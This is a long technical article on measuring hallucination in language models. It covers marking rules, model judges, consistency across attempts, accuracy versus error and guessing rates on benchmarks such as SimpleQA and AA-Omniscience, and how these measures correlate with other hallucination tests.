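A biased marking rule also distorts research that treats its verdicts as correct. A hallucination detector gives each reply a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

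One simple detector is perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a reply were under the model that wrote it. On Mistral's replies to Natural Questions, Janiak and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.852 using ROUGE to mark the replies, but only 0.584 using the judge. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. They report the drop as 45.9%, the largest among the established detectors they tested, but they divided by the new value. Dividing by the old value, as is more usual, gives 31%.

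A detector based only on the length of a reply had an even higher AUROC under ROUGE, 0.934, but fell to 0.634 under the judge. If a marking rule marks long replies wrong, anything that tracks length will seem to detect hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues also duplicated sentences in Mistral's replies, making them longer without changing any facts, and the measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The bias does not always favour the detector, as perplexity did better under the judge than under ROUGE on Llama's replies to TriviaQA.

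Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when marking errors are harmless to such comparisons. Let *A* be a detector's true AUROC, *a* the share of "correct" marks that are right, and *b* the share of "wrong" marks that are right. If the marking errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

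measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*A* − 0.5).

For example, if 90% of the marks of each kind are right, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 will have a measured AUROC of 0.70. All detectors lose the same proportion of their advantage over guessing, so their order stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1. But if the marking errors and the detector's scores both depend on the length of the reply, the formula no longer holds and the order can change. Two benchmarks that share a marking rule can also agree because of the rule, even if they measure different things.

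Santilli and colleagues confirmed the problem in tests of seven marking rules across four question sets, four models and eight methods of detecting likely errors. Detectors that used only the length of a reply were competitive when word overlap determined which replies were correct, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness.

They also had people mark 450 one-sentence replies by a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Each reply received four human marks, which they compared using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

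ROUGE-L had a kappa of about 0.2 with the human marks at a threshold of 0.3, and 0 at a threshold of 0.5. A version that requires every word of the reference answer to appear in the reply, in order, reached 0.71 to 0.75. This version is close to containment and does not depend on the length of the reply. The two model judges reached 0.80 to 0.87, about the same as the agreement between human marks (0.83 to 0.86). One judge was a general-purpose model with a prompt, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts.

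However, people were instructed to compare each reply with the reference answer, ignore their own knowledge, and accept extra information unless it changed or contradicted the meaning. Someone following those instructions would accept the reply that dates penicillin to 1938. The high kappa is good evidence that a model can replace a person in comparing answers, but it doesn't show whether either would notice a false statement elsewhere in the reply.

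### Errors of model judges

Model judges can accept false answers, especially long ones. Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 86 replies that people had marked wrong when InstructGPT received only the question, and found that 47 contained claims they could not trace to a source. InstructGPT, judging its own replies, accepted 30 of these 47. BEM, a small model trained to compare answers, accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT made enough errors as a judge to reverse the ranking of the two prompting methods. It marked 77.1% of replies correct when the prompt had no examples and 67.8% when it had them, while people marked 71.4% and 75.8% correct.

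Judges also reject correct answers. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, GPT-4 rejected 137, InstructGPT 149 and BEM 217. The judges accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference only in wording, but did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. A judge that follows its instructions will reproduce the mistakes in the reference answers.

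These judges are old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But using a more capable judge does not correct a faulty reference answer, and the judge may still ignore a false date if it is prompted to check only the name. Santilli and colleagues warn that reliability can also vary with the judge and the wording of its prompt.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, *r* the share of correct replies that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of other replies that it accepts. Then

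measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct replies and accepts 10% of false ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will score 61%, because the errors nearly cancel out. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 86.5%, and a third of the replies that the judge marks wrong will be correct. The stronger model still scores higher, but the weaker model can overtake it if the judge accepts a larger share of the weaker model's false replies, perhaps because they are longer.

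Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human marks before using it on a new task. If a model is right 90% of the time, a purely random sample of 200 replies will include only about 20 false ones, too few to estimate how often the judge accepts falsehoods. It is better to draw 100 replies at random from those the judge accepted and 100 from those it rejected, and to have people mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

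Suppose the judge accepted 80% of all replies, and people then check 100 accepted and 100 rejected replies. They find that 3 of the accepted replies are wrong and 20 of the rejected ones are correct. The corrected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 81.6%. Although only 3% of the replies the judge accepted are false, it accepted 13% of all the false replies. People have to check each model's replies separately, since the judge's error rates may differ between models.

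### Why one reply per question is not enough

Chat models normally generate replies with some randomness, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a false one the next. A test that collects one reply per question measures average accuracy but does not show how the errors are distributed.

Two models can both score 80% but differ in consistency. One answers the same 80% of the questions correctly every time and always fails the rest. The other has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If each question is asked four times, the consistent model is right all four times on 80% of the questions, and the erratic one on only about 41% (0.8⁴). But the erratic model answers 99.8% of them correctly at least once. It has stored nearly all the facts but recalls them unreliably, while the consistent model may lack a fifth of them.

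*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind built around this difference. The benchmark has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in groups of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and compared their accuracy on a single attempt with how often they succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and the related tasks in a group.

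The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every group. By the stricter standard of consistent success, they averaged 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result by this standard, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

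The gap may be quite different on factual questions, because the exam does not test factual recall and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues wrote each group around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the tasks are unusually likely to expose inconsistency. Still, the top models' results show that a model can score close to 100% on single attempts and be noticeably less reliable when people repeatedly ask it the same kind of thing.

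Some researchers have the model always choose the most probable next word, which makes its replies more repeatable. This does not solve the problem, because it tests only one of the replies that users might receive.

### A marking procedure for chat models

The evidence supports using a model judge, with human checks, in preference to exact match or ROUGE. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Put every question to each model in the same words, with the settings its users normally get, and keep the full replies. Asking for a bare answer does not make exact match safe, because Janiak and colleagues found that models frequently ignored instructions to be brief.
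2. Collect at least four replies to each question. Report the average accuracy, the share of questions that the model always got right and the share that it never got right. If several models never get a question right, check the reference answer.
3. Use one judge for all the models, preferably not one of the models being compared. Give it every accepted reference answer and have it label each reply correct, wrong or unanswered, instead of counting refusals as hallucinations, as Janiak and colleagues did.
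4. Run a containment check as well, since it costs almost nothing, and read some of the replies on which it disagrees with the judge. These are good places to look for marking errors, but they are too unusual a sample for estimating how common the errors are.
5. Have people mark a sample of accepted and rejected replies from each model, then correct the scores as described above. If the correction changes the order of the models, mark more replies before drawing a conclusion.
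6. In the same sample, have people look up the other facts in each reply, and report how many "correct" replies contain a false statement. Long passages need claim-by-claim marking, but for a sentence or two this is quick. The reply about penicillin would then count as a correct answer and also as a hallucination.

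## Counting wrong answers separately from unanswered questions

When a judge labels each reply correct, wrong or unanswered, accuracy counts only the correct replies. Other measures use the counts of wrong and unanswered replies, and the choice among them can change which of two models appears to hallucinate less.

### Five measures from three counts

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *a* the number of abstentions (replies that give no answer) and *N* the total number of questions. The last column of the table is for a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 30.

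| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 50% |
| Error rate | *i* / *N* | 20% |
| Precision when answering | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 71% |
| Guessing rate | *i* / (*i* + *a*) | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | 30 |

Precision is the share of the questions a model attempts that it gets right. The guessing rate is the share of the questions it did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The Omniscience Index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

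Artificial Analysis usually publishes accuracy and the guessing rate without the error rate, but the error rate follows from them:

error rate = guessing rate × (1 − accuracy).

In the example, the model answered 50% of the questions correctly and guessed on 40% of the rest, so it got 20% of all the questions wrong.

### When accuracy settles the error rate

If two models both attempt every question, *a* is zero for each, and each model's error rate is exactly 1 − accuracy. The model with the higher accuracy therefore has the lower error rate, so accuracy is a reliable proxy for error rate on that test.

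Some chat models leave almost no questions unanswered. OpenAI (2025) reported that its o3 model had an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51% on SimpleQA, which add up to 100%. The figures were 20% and 79% for o4-mini, and 47% and 44% for the older o1, which left 9% of the questions unanswered.

When a model abstains on some questions, its accuracy sets only an upper limit on its error rate. A model that scores 91.5% on TriviaQA answered at most 8.5% of the questions wrongly, provided the marking is right. A score of 36.1% on Natural Questions is compatible with any error rate from zero to 63.9%. If nobody recorded the abstentions, accuracy is therefore informative about false statements mainly when it is very high.

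For two models, the difference in error rates is

error₂ − error₁ = (accuracy₁ − accuracy₂) + (unanswered₁ − unanswered₂),

where "unanswered" is the share of all questions on which a model abstained. If the second model is 5 points more accurate but leaves 20 points fewer questions unanswered, it makes 15 points more errors. Accuracy is sure to put two models in the right order only if they differ more in accuracy than in how often they abstain.

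### Two points of accuracy and 49 points of error

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two small models with nearly the same accuracy. The first three rows below are OpenAI's, and the others are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 75% | 26% |
| Unanswered | 1% | 52% |
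| Precision when answering | 24% | 46% |
| Guessing rate | 99% | 33% |
| Omniscience Index | −51 | −4 |

Judged by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. For every 100 questions it gives two more right answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones.

The table also contains two different "hallucination rates". OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for the guessing rate, which would be 99% and 33%. GPT-5-thinking-mini has the lower rate under both definitions, but a figure under one cannot be compared with a figure under the other.

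It is easy to mistake a guessing rate for an error rate. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Accuracy and error rate on the same questions cannot add up to more than 100%, so the 88% cannot be an error rate. As a guessing rate, it applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, which makes the error rate about 40%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the Index of 13 that the article also reports.

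### Right and wrong answers that rise together

OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini also gives results for PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. On these questions, o3 was more accurate than o1 but had a higher hallucination rate. The report describes this rate only as how often the model hallucinated. It is probably the error rate, because OpenAI used the term that way a few months later, and the last three columns below assume that it is.

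| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Unanswered | Precision | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | 75% |

o3 had a higher accuracy score than o1 but twice the hallucination rate, so someone who saw only the accuracy scores would wrongly conclude that o3 hallucinated less. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some accurate and some not. The results are consistent with this, since o3's share of unanswered questions was 29 percentage points lower than o1's, while its share of correct answers was 12 points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher. But o3 may also have known more than o1, and these totals cannot separate greater knowledge from greater willingness to answer. OpenAI said that the cause needed more research.

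Accuracy puts o3 and o4-mini in the right order. They differed by 23 percentage points in accuracy and only 8 in abstention rate, so the difference in knowledge determined their order.

PersonQA is weak evidence about models in general. It is internal to OpenAI, and the software developer Willison (2025) could find no further details about it. He thought the doubling was interesting but doubted it deserved dozens of headlines.

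The results suggest that a model able to reason before it answers won't necessarily recognise when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported that o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason first, abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which do not. OpenAI said the o1 models might be using the extra reasoning to recognise gaps in their knowledge. But o3 and o4-mini also reason first, and they left almost no SimpleQA questions unanswered. How often models abstain can therefore change sharply from one generation to the next, even among those that reason first.

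### A test that invites "I don't know"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis built to measure both knowledge and abstention. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from several developers, and removed those that were too easy, too similar or ambiguous. It also rewrote some questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

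The test is closed-book. The prompt asks for just the answer, and tells the model to say so if it does not know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The guessing rate therefore measures how a model behaves after it has been told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users tell a chatbot this, and a model may guess more often when they don't.

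A model judge labels each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers add nothing to the accuracy score. They are included in the denominator of the guessing rate but are not counted as guesses.

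Error rates also depend on how hedged replies are graded. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's judge give the example of a reply that says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but suggests two possible names. The judge is told to label this reply as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer is wrong if it contradicts the reference, "even if the contradiction is hedged". A model that offers tentative guesses could therefore have a lower error rate on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA without behaving any differently.

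Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero on the Index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The two most accurate models, GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting and xAI's Grok 4, both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 had a guessing rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. As a result, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49% of all the questions, compared with 39% for Grok 4.

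### The same two models under each measure

The contrast is greater between GPT-5 (high) and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model with an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, gives Haiku's guessing rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and guessing rates, ignoring partial answers.

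| Measure | Divided by | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All questions | 39% | 16% |
| Error rate | All questions | 49% | 22% |
| Precision when answering | Questions answered | 44% | 42% |
| Guessing rate | Questions not answered correctly | 81% | 26% |
| Omniscience Index | All questions | −10 | −6 |

GPT-5 has much higher accuracy, but Haiku has much lower error and guessing rates. Their precision is too close to say which model is better on that measure.

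On 100 of these questions, GPT-5 would give 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones, while Haiku would give 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones and mostly decline the rest. Haiku would therefore give fewer than half as many wrong answers. But knowing which model gave an answer hardly helps a person decide whether to believe it, because 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's are wrong.

Declining to answer still helped Haiku. It can answer far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5, and it matched GPT-5's precision only by declining most of the questions it could not answer correctly. Declining these questions lowers its guessing rate, whereas precision doesn't show how many it declined.

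The choice of denominator should depend on how the measure will be used. A company that offers a model to customers, and would be responsible for every false statement, should look at the error rate. A reader deciding how far to trust a particular answer needs precision. The guessing rate suits a developer who wants to know whether training has taught a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly, or who plans to send declined questions to a search engine.

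The Index also depends on a choice about how heavily to penalize wrong answers. It adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point instead. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, reversing their current order. GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.83 of the reward for a right one.

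### Results from late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, revised others that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. It now calls the Index the "Net Score".

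The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The error rates and the two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Error rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | 22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
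| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

Among these four models, the ones with higher accuracy also give more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same Net Score, yet Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers. The pattern may not hold for models in general, since each of these four is near the top of at least one ranking. A model can lead on accuracy by guessing often, or have the lowest guessing rate by leaving questions unanswered. The two rankings also had different leaders in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy and Grok 4.20 first for lowest guessing rate.

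Newer models have since taken the top places for accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon conflict. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the 4.2% rate to an update of version 1.1 on 7 November. Artificial Analysis' own pages list 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, so Voss almost certainly gave Argon's figure for Carbon. The article's similarity to an earlier description of Argon supports this. Voss calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) called Argon's rate the lowest among models scoring at least 45 on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of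 models.

That September page gives Argon a guessing rate of 15%, which is also correct, but for the original question set (version 1). On version 1.1, Argon's rate is 4% and Carbon's is 11%.

Argon's accuracy barely changed between the versions (50% and 48%), and neither did GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate (51% and 50%). Argon's guessing rate may have fallen so far because faulty questions were removed. Argon got only about 7.5% of the original questions wrong, so a few percent of bad reference answers could account for a large part of its errors. The same bad references would have mattered less for GPT-6 Astra, which got about 19% wrong. If this explanation is right, the guessing rates of the most cautious models are the most sensitive to mistakes in the benchmark.

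### Limits of the guessing rate

A low guessing rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declines every question has a guessing rate of zero, the best possible, and is useless. In June 2026, the lowest guessing rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that cannot have known many of the answers and so must have declined most of the questions.

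Combining the two measures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model that always abstained would score zero on the Omniscience Index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 tests. Jackson and colleagues point out that no model came close to this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. In the current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scores the two measures separately, giving up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for not guessing. A model that always abstained would get 5 points, all for not guessing, while GPT-5 (high), with its 2025 results, would get 4.85 points (3.9 for accuracy and 0.95 for not guessing).

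A subtler problem is that the guessing rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so the set of questions differs between models. In the 2025 tests, that set was 61% of the questions for GPT-5 (high) and 84% for Haiku. The set shrinks as a model learns more, which can raise the guessing rate even if the model gives no more wrong answers than before.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its guessing rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. A later version correctly answers 30 of the questions that the first version declined, so it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its guessing rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The later version gives no new wrong answers and is plainly the better model, but its "hallucination rate" has more than doubled.

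The two sets of questions may also differ in how hard it is for a model to detect that it lacks the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply output "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to assess whether it has enough to answer. A model with broader knowledge may face more of these borderline cases, which could partly explain a high guessing rate.

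Anyone who has the marked replies can avoid the mismatch by comparing two models only on the questions that neither answered correctly, which gives both guessing rates the same denominator. This comparison leaves out every question that only one model got right, including those the other answered incorrectly, so the error rate on the full set still has to be reported with it.

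## Testing whether the score predicts other measures of hallucination

A wrong answer to a short factual question is only one kind of hallucination. A model can also describe a shop that does not exist, repeat a popular myth or contradict a document the user supplied. People who use question-answering accuracy as a proxy for all of these assume that models with high accuracy also hallucinate less in the other ways. Researchers can check this by scoring many models on both accuracy and another measure of hallucination, then comparing the two rankings.

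### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau compares the models in pairs. It is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the tests agree on 80% of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties,

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

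Both statistics are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Rho is usually larger than tau on the same data, so a tau from one study should not be compared directly with a rho from another.

A good proxy should correlate strongly with other measures of the same thing and less strongly with measures of different things. Social scientists call these two properties convergent validity and discriminant validity. If a spelling test correlates as strongly with arithmetic tests as with other spelling tests, it may mostly measure how good pupils are at schoolwork.

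Language models have a similar problem, because large, well-trained models do better at almost everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that, for chat models, the correlation between pairs of general capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, averaged 0.675. A correlation of about 0.7 between TriviaQA and a hallucination test could therefore arise simply because stronger models do better on both.

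### Agreement with new factual questions

Accuracy is a good predictor of performance on other tests that use short factual questions. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) had a language model write new questions from Wikipedia passages and checked that each passage supported the answer. They favoured questions that some models got right and others got wrong. A model judge then marked the replies. Only wrong answers counted as hallucinations, so abstaining did not worsen a model's score.

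They compared the new ranking with the same models' results on three older tests. They list 24 models but count 190 pairs, the number 20 models would form, so the correlations probably cover only 20 of the models.

| Older test | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.798 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.289 | 0.406 |

TriviaQA put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order as the new questions did. SimpleQA matched the new questions on only about four more of the 190 pairs, too few to show that it predicts the ranking better. Neither test could have done much better, because the new test's own ranking varies between versions. When Deniz and colleagues generated it three times, the average tau between versions was about 0.74. TriviaQA therefore predicted the ranking nearly as well as another version of the new test would have.

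This is good evidence that memorised questions do not explain the TriviaQA ranking, since the models could not have seen the new questions in training. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of hallucination, because Deniz and colleagues designed the new questions to cover the same ground as the old ones. The models also abstained on only 2.3% of questions on average, and the model that abstained most often, Qwen3.5-4B, did so on 10.1%. With so few abstentions, the study came close to comparing two accuracy scores.

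Bang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PreciseWikiQA, a set of 5,000 short questions in HalluLens. A language model writes new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, with equal numbers at each of ten difficulty levels. In a sample they checked, 97.2% of the automatically written reference answers were correct. They found that PreciseWikiQA and SimpleQA ranked models similarly, but reported no correlation coefficient. The models differed widely in how often they abstained, from 1% of questions for Mistral Nemo to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B.

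Some evidence also indicates that factual knowledge helps with tasks other than answering short questions. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that, among 14 models, those that described people and things more accurately in Chinese were also better at locating false passages in Chinese text (rho = 0.741). The paper suggests that both tasks rely on the same memory for facts. Neither measure was question-answering accuracy, but the result supports the idea behind using that accuracy as a proxy, that a model uses the same stored facts in different tasks.

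### Questions about things that do not exist

Another part of HalluLens measures whether a model will describe something that doesn't exist. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 questions about invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which they named by mixing parts of real names. They had language models make up businesses, events and products for another 1,950 questions. A reply counts as a hallucination if it treats the invented thing as real.

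GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the 13 models on PreciseWikiQA, 52.6%, but ranked tenth at rejecting invented names. It accepted 42.3% of them, averaged over the two groups of questions. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 8.7%, but ranked second at rejecting invented names, accepting 13.2%.

Bang and colleagues published enough figures to calculate how well each measure from the previous section predicts the models' ranking on invented names. In the table, a positive rho means that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. Lower error and guessing rates count as better.

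| Measure on PreciseWikiQA | Spearman's rho with rejecting invented names |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.05 |
| Precision when answering | 0.62 |
| Error rate | 0.84 |
| Guessing rate | 0.86 |

All four measures come from the same replies to the same questions. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how often models accepted invented names, while the error and guessing rates predicted this well. These estimates are rough because there were only 13 models, and the underlying correlation for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

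This is probably because rejecting an invented name depends on how readily a model declines to answer, which accuracy does not reward. A model that declines real questions when it lacks the answer will often decline questions about invented names too. Some of this is indiscriminate caution, since Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the real questions. A single model judged refusals in both tests, so any consistent errors in its judgments could have raised the correlations.

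Larger models usually know more, but they are not always better at recognising that something does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), another test with non-existent concepts, found that Qwen 3 models generally abstained more appropriately as their size increased to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated much more. The largest Llama 3 model tested, at 70 billion parameters, also did worse than smaller ones. Training on specialist material had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, abstained more appropriately than the original, but specialist versions of Mistral hallucinated more than the originals.

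Jackson and colleagues found a similar split on real questions in AA-Omniscience. Among models with downloadable weights, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the guessing rate did not consistently fall. A model can therefore become more accurate and more capable overall without guessing less.

### Repeated misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. One question is "What happens if you wake a sleepwalker?", and the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. A model can get this wrong even if it has learned the facts about sleepwalking, because the myth may appear on many websites in its training data. Trivia accuracy does not necessarily predict this kind of error, since quiz questions seldom have a popular false answer.

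The weak correlation in SSP-Bench fits this explanation. TruthfulQA's tau with the new factual questions was 0.289, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). But Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability at 0.812 among 26 chat models and 0.697 among 27 base models. They concluded that the test mostly measures capability, despite its reputation as a test of truthfulness.

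Two differences between the studies may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Ren and colleagues compared TruthfulQA with overall ability, whereas Deniz and colleagues compared it with factual recall. The chat models in the earlier study also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion (Mixtral 8x22B), while most of the models in SSP-Bench were strong and had similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to find.

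TruthfulQA also has marking problems that could weaken its correlation with any other measure. MC1, the version most researchers use, compares the probabilities the model assigns to several prepared answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model does not write an answer itself. A false answer may therefore be the most probable because its tone resembles the model's usual style.

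Bang and colleagues examined the errors of Llama 3.1 405B and found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of TruthfulQA, on which the model may have been right even though MC1 marked it wrong. Some reference answers are also dubious. One question asks who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", and the reference answer is that nobody knows. Llama models answered that people often attribute it to Sigmund Freud, though there is no solid evidence that he said it. This answer is true and more informative, but it is marked wrong. The finding that TriviaQA scores don't predict TruthfulQA scores is therefore weaker evidence against the proxy than the results on invented names.

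### Faithfulness to a document

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) scored 20 models on 15 tasks. Six tasks make up a factuality score, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and two tests in which the model judges whether statements are true. The other nine make up a faithfulness score and cover summarising, reading comprehension, following instructions and detecting unsupported answers.

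Knowing more facts can be a disadvantage in some faithfulness tests. NQ-Swap uses documents from Natural Questions but replaces the answer in each document with a random one of the same type, such as another person's name. The model has to give the replacement, so it is marked wrong if it recalls the true answer instead.

Even so, models with high factuality scores tended to have high faithfulness scores. For the 17 models whose two scores Hong and colleagues list, rho is 0.70, about the same as the average correlation between the capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study. Model size helps explain this correlation. In the Bloom family, for example, going from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters raised factuality from 26.5 to 32.1 and faithfulness from 34.3 to 38.4.

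Comparing each base model with versions that received further training keeps size constant. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Version after further training | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
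| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The two scores moved in opposite directions in three of the seven comparisons. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, lowered Mistral 7B's factuality score but made the model more faithful to its input by almost the same number of points. Judged by factuality alone, the model would seem to have become worse. Hong and colleagues trace the fall to question answering and hallucination detection, and the gain mainly to following instructions and summarising.

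The size of these changes is uncertain because instruction tuning changes how a model words its replies. Wording can affect both the model's question-answering score and its summary score, which Hong and colleagues measured with ROUGE. But the results do not support the idea that a change in factual accuracy indicates a matching change in faithfulness.

### Separating accuracy from general ability

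Researchers need a general measure of ability before they can test whether TriviaQA adds anything to it. To build one, Ren and colleagues rescaled scores on 12 capability benchmarks so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which models differ most. The resulting single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

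A standard formula then removes the part of a correlation that general ability accounts for. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between accuracy and a hallucination test, *r*₂ the correlation between accuracy and general ability, and *r*₃ the correlation between the hallucination test and general ability. The remaining correlation is

(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)).

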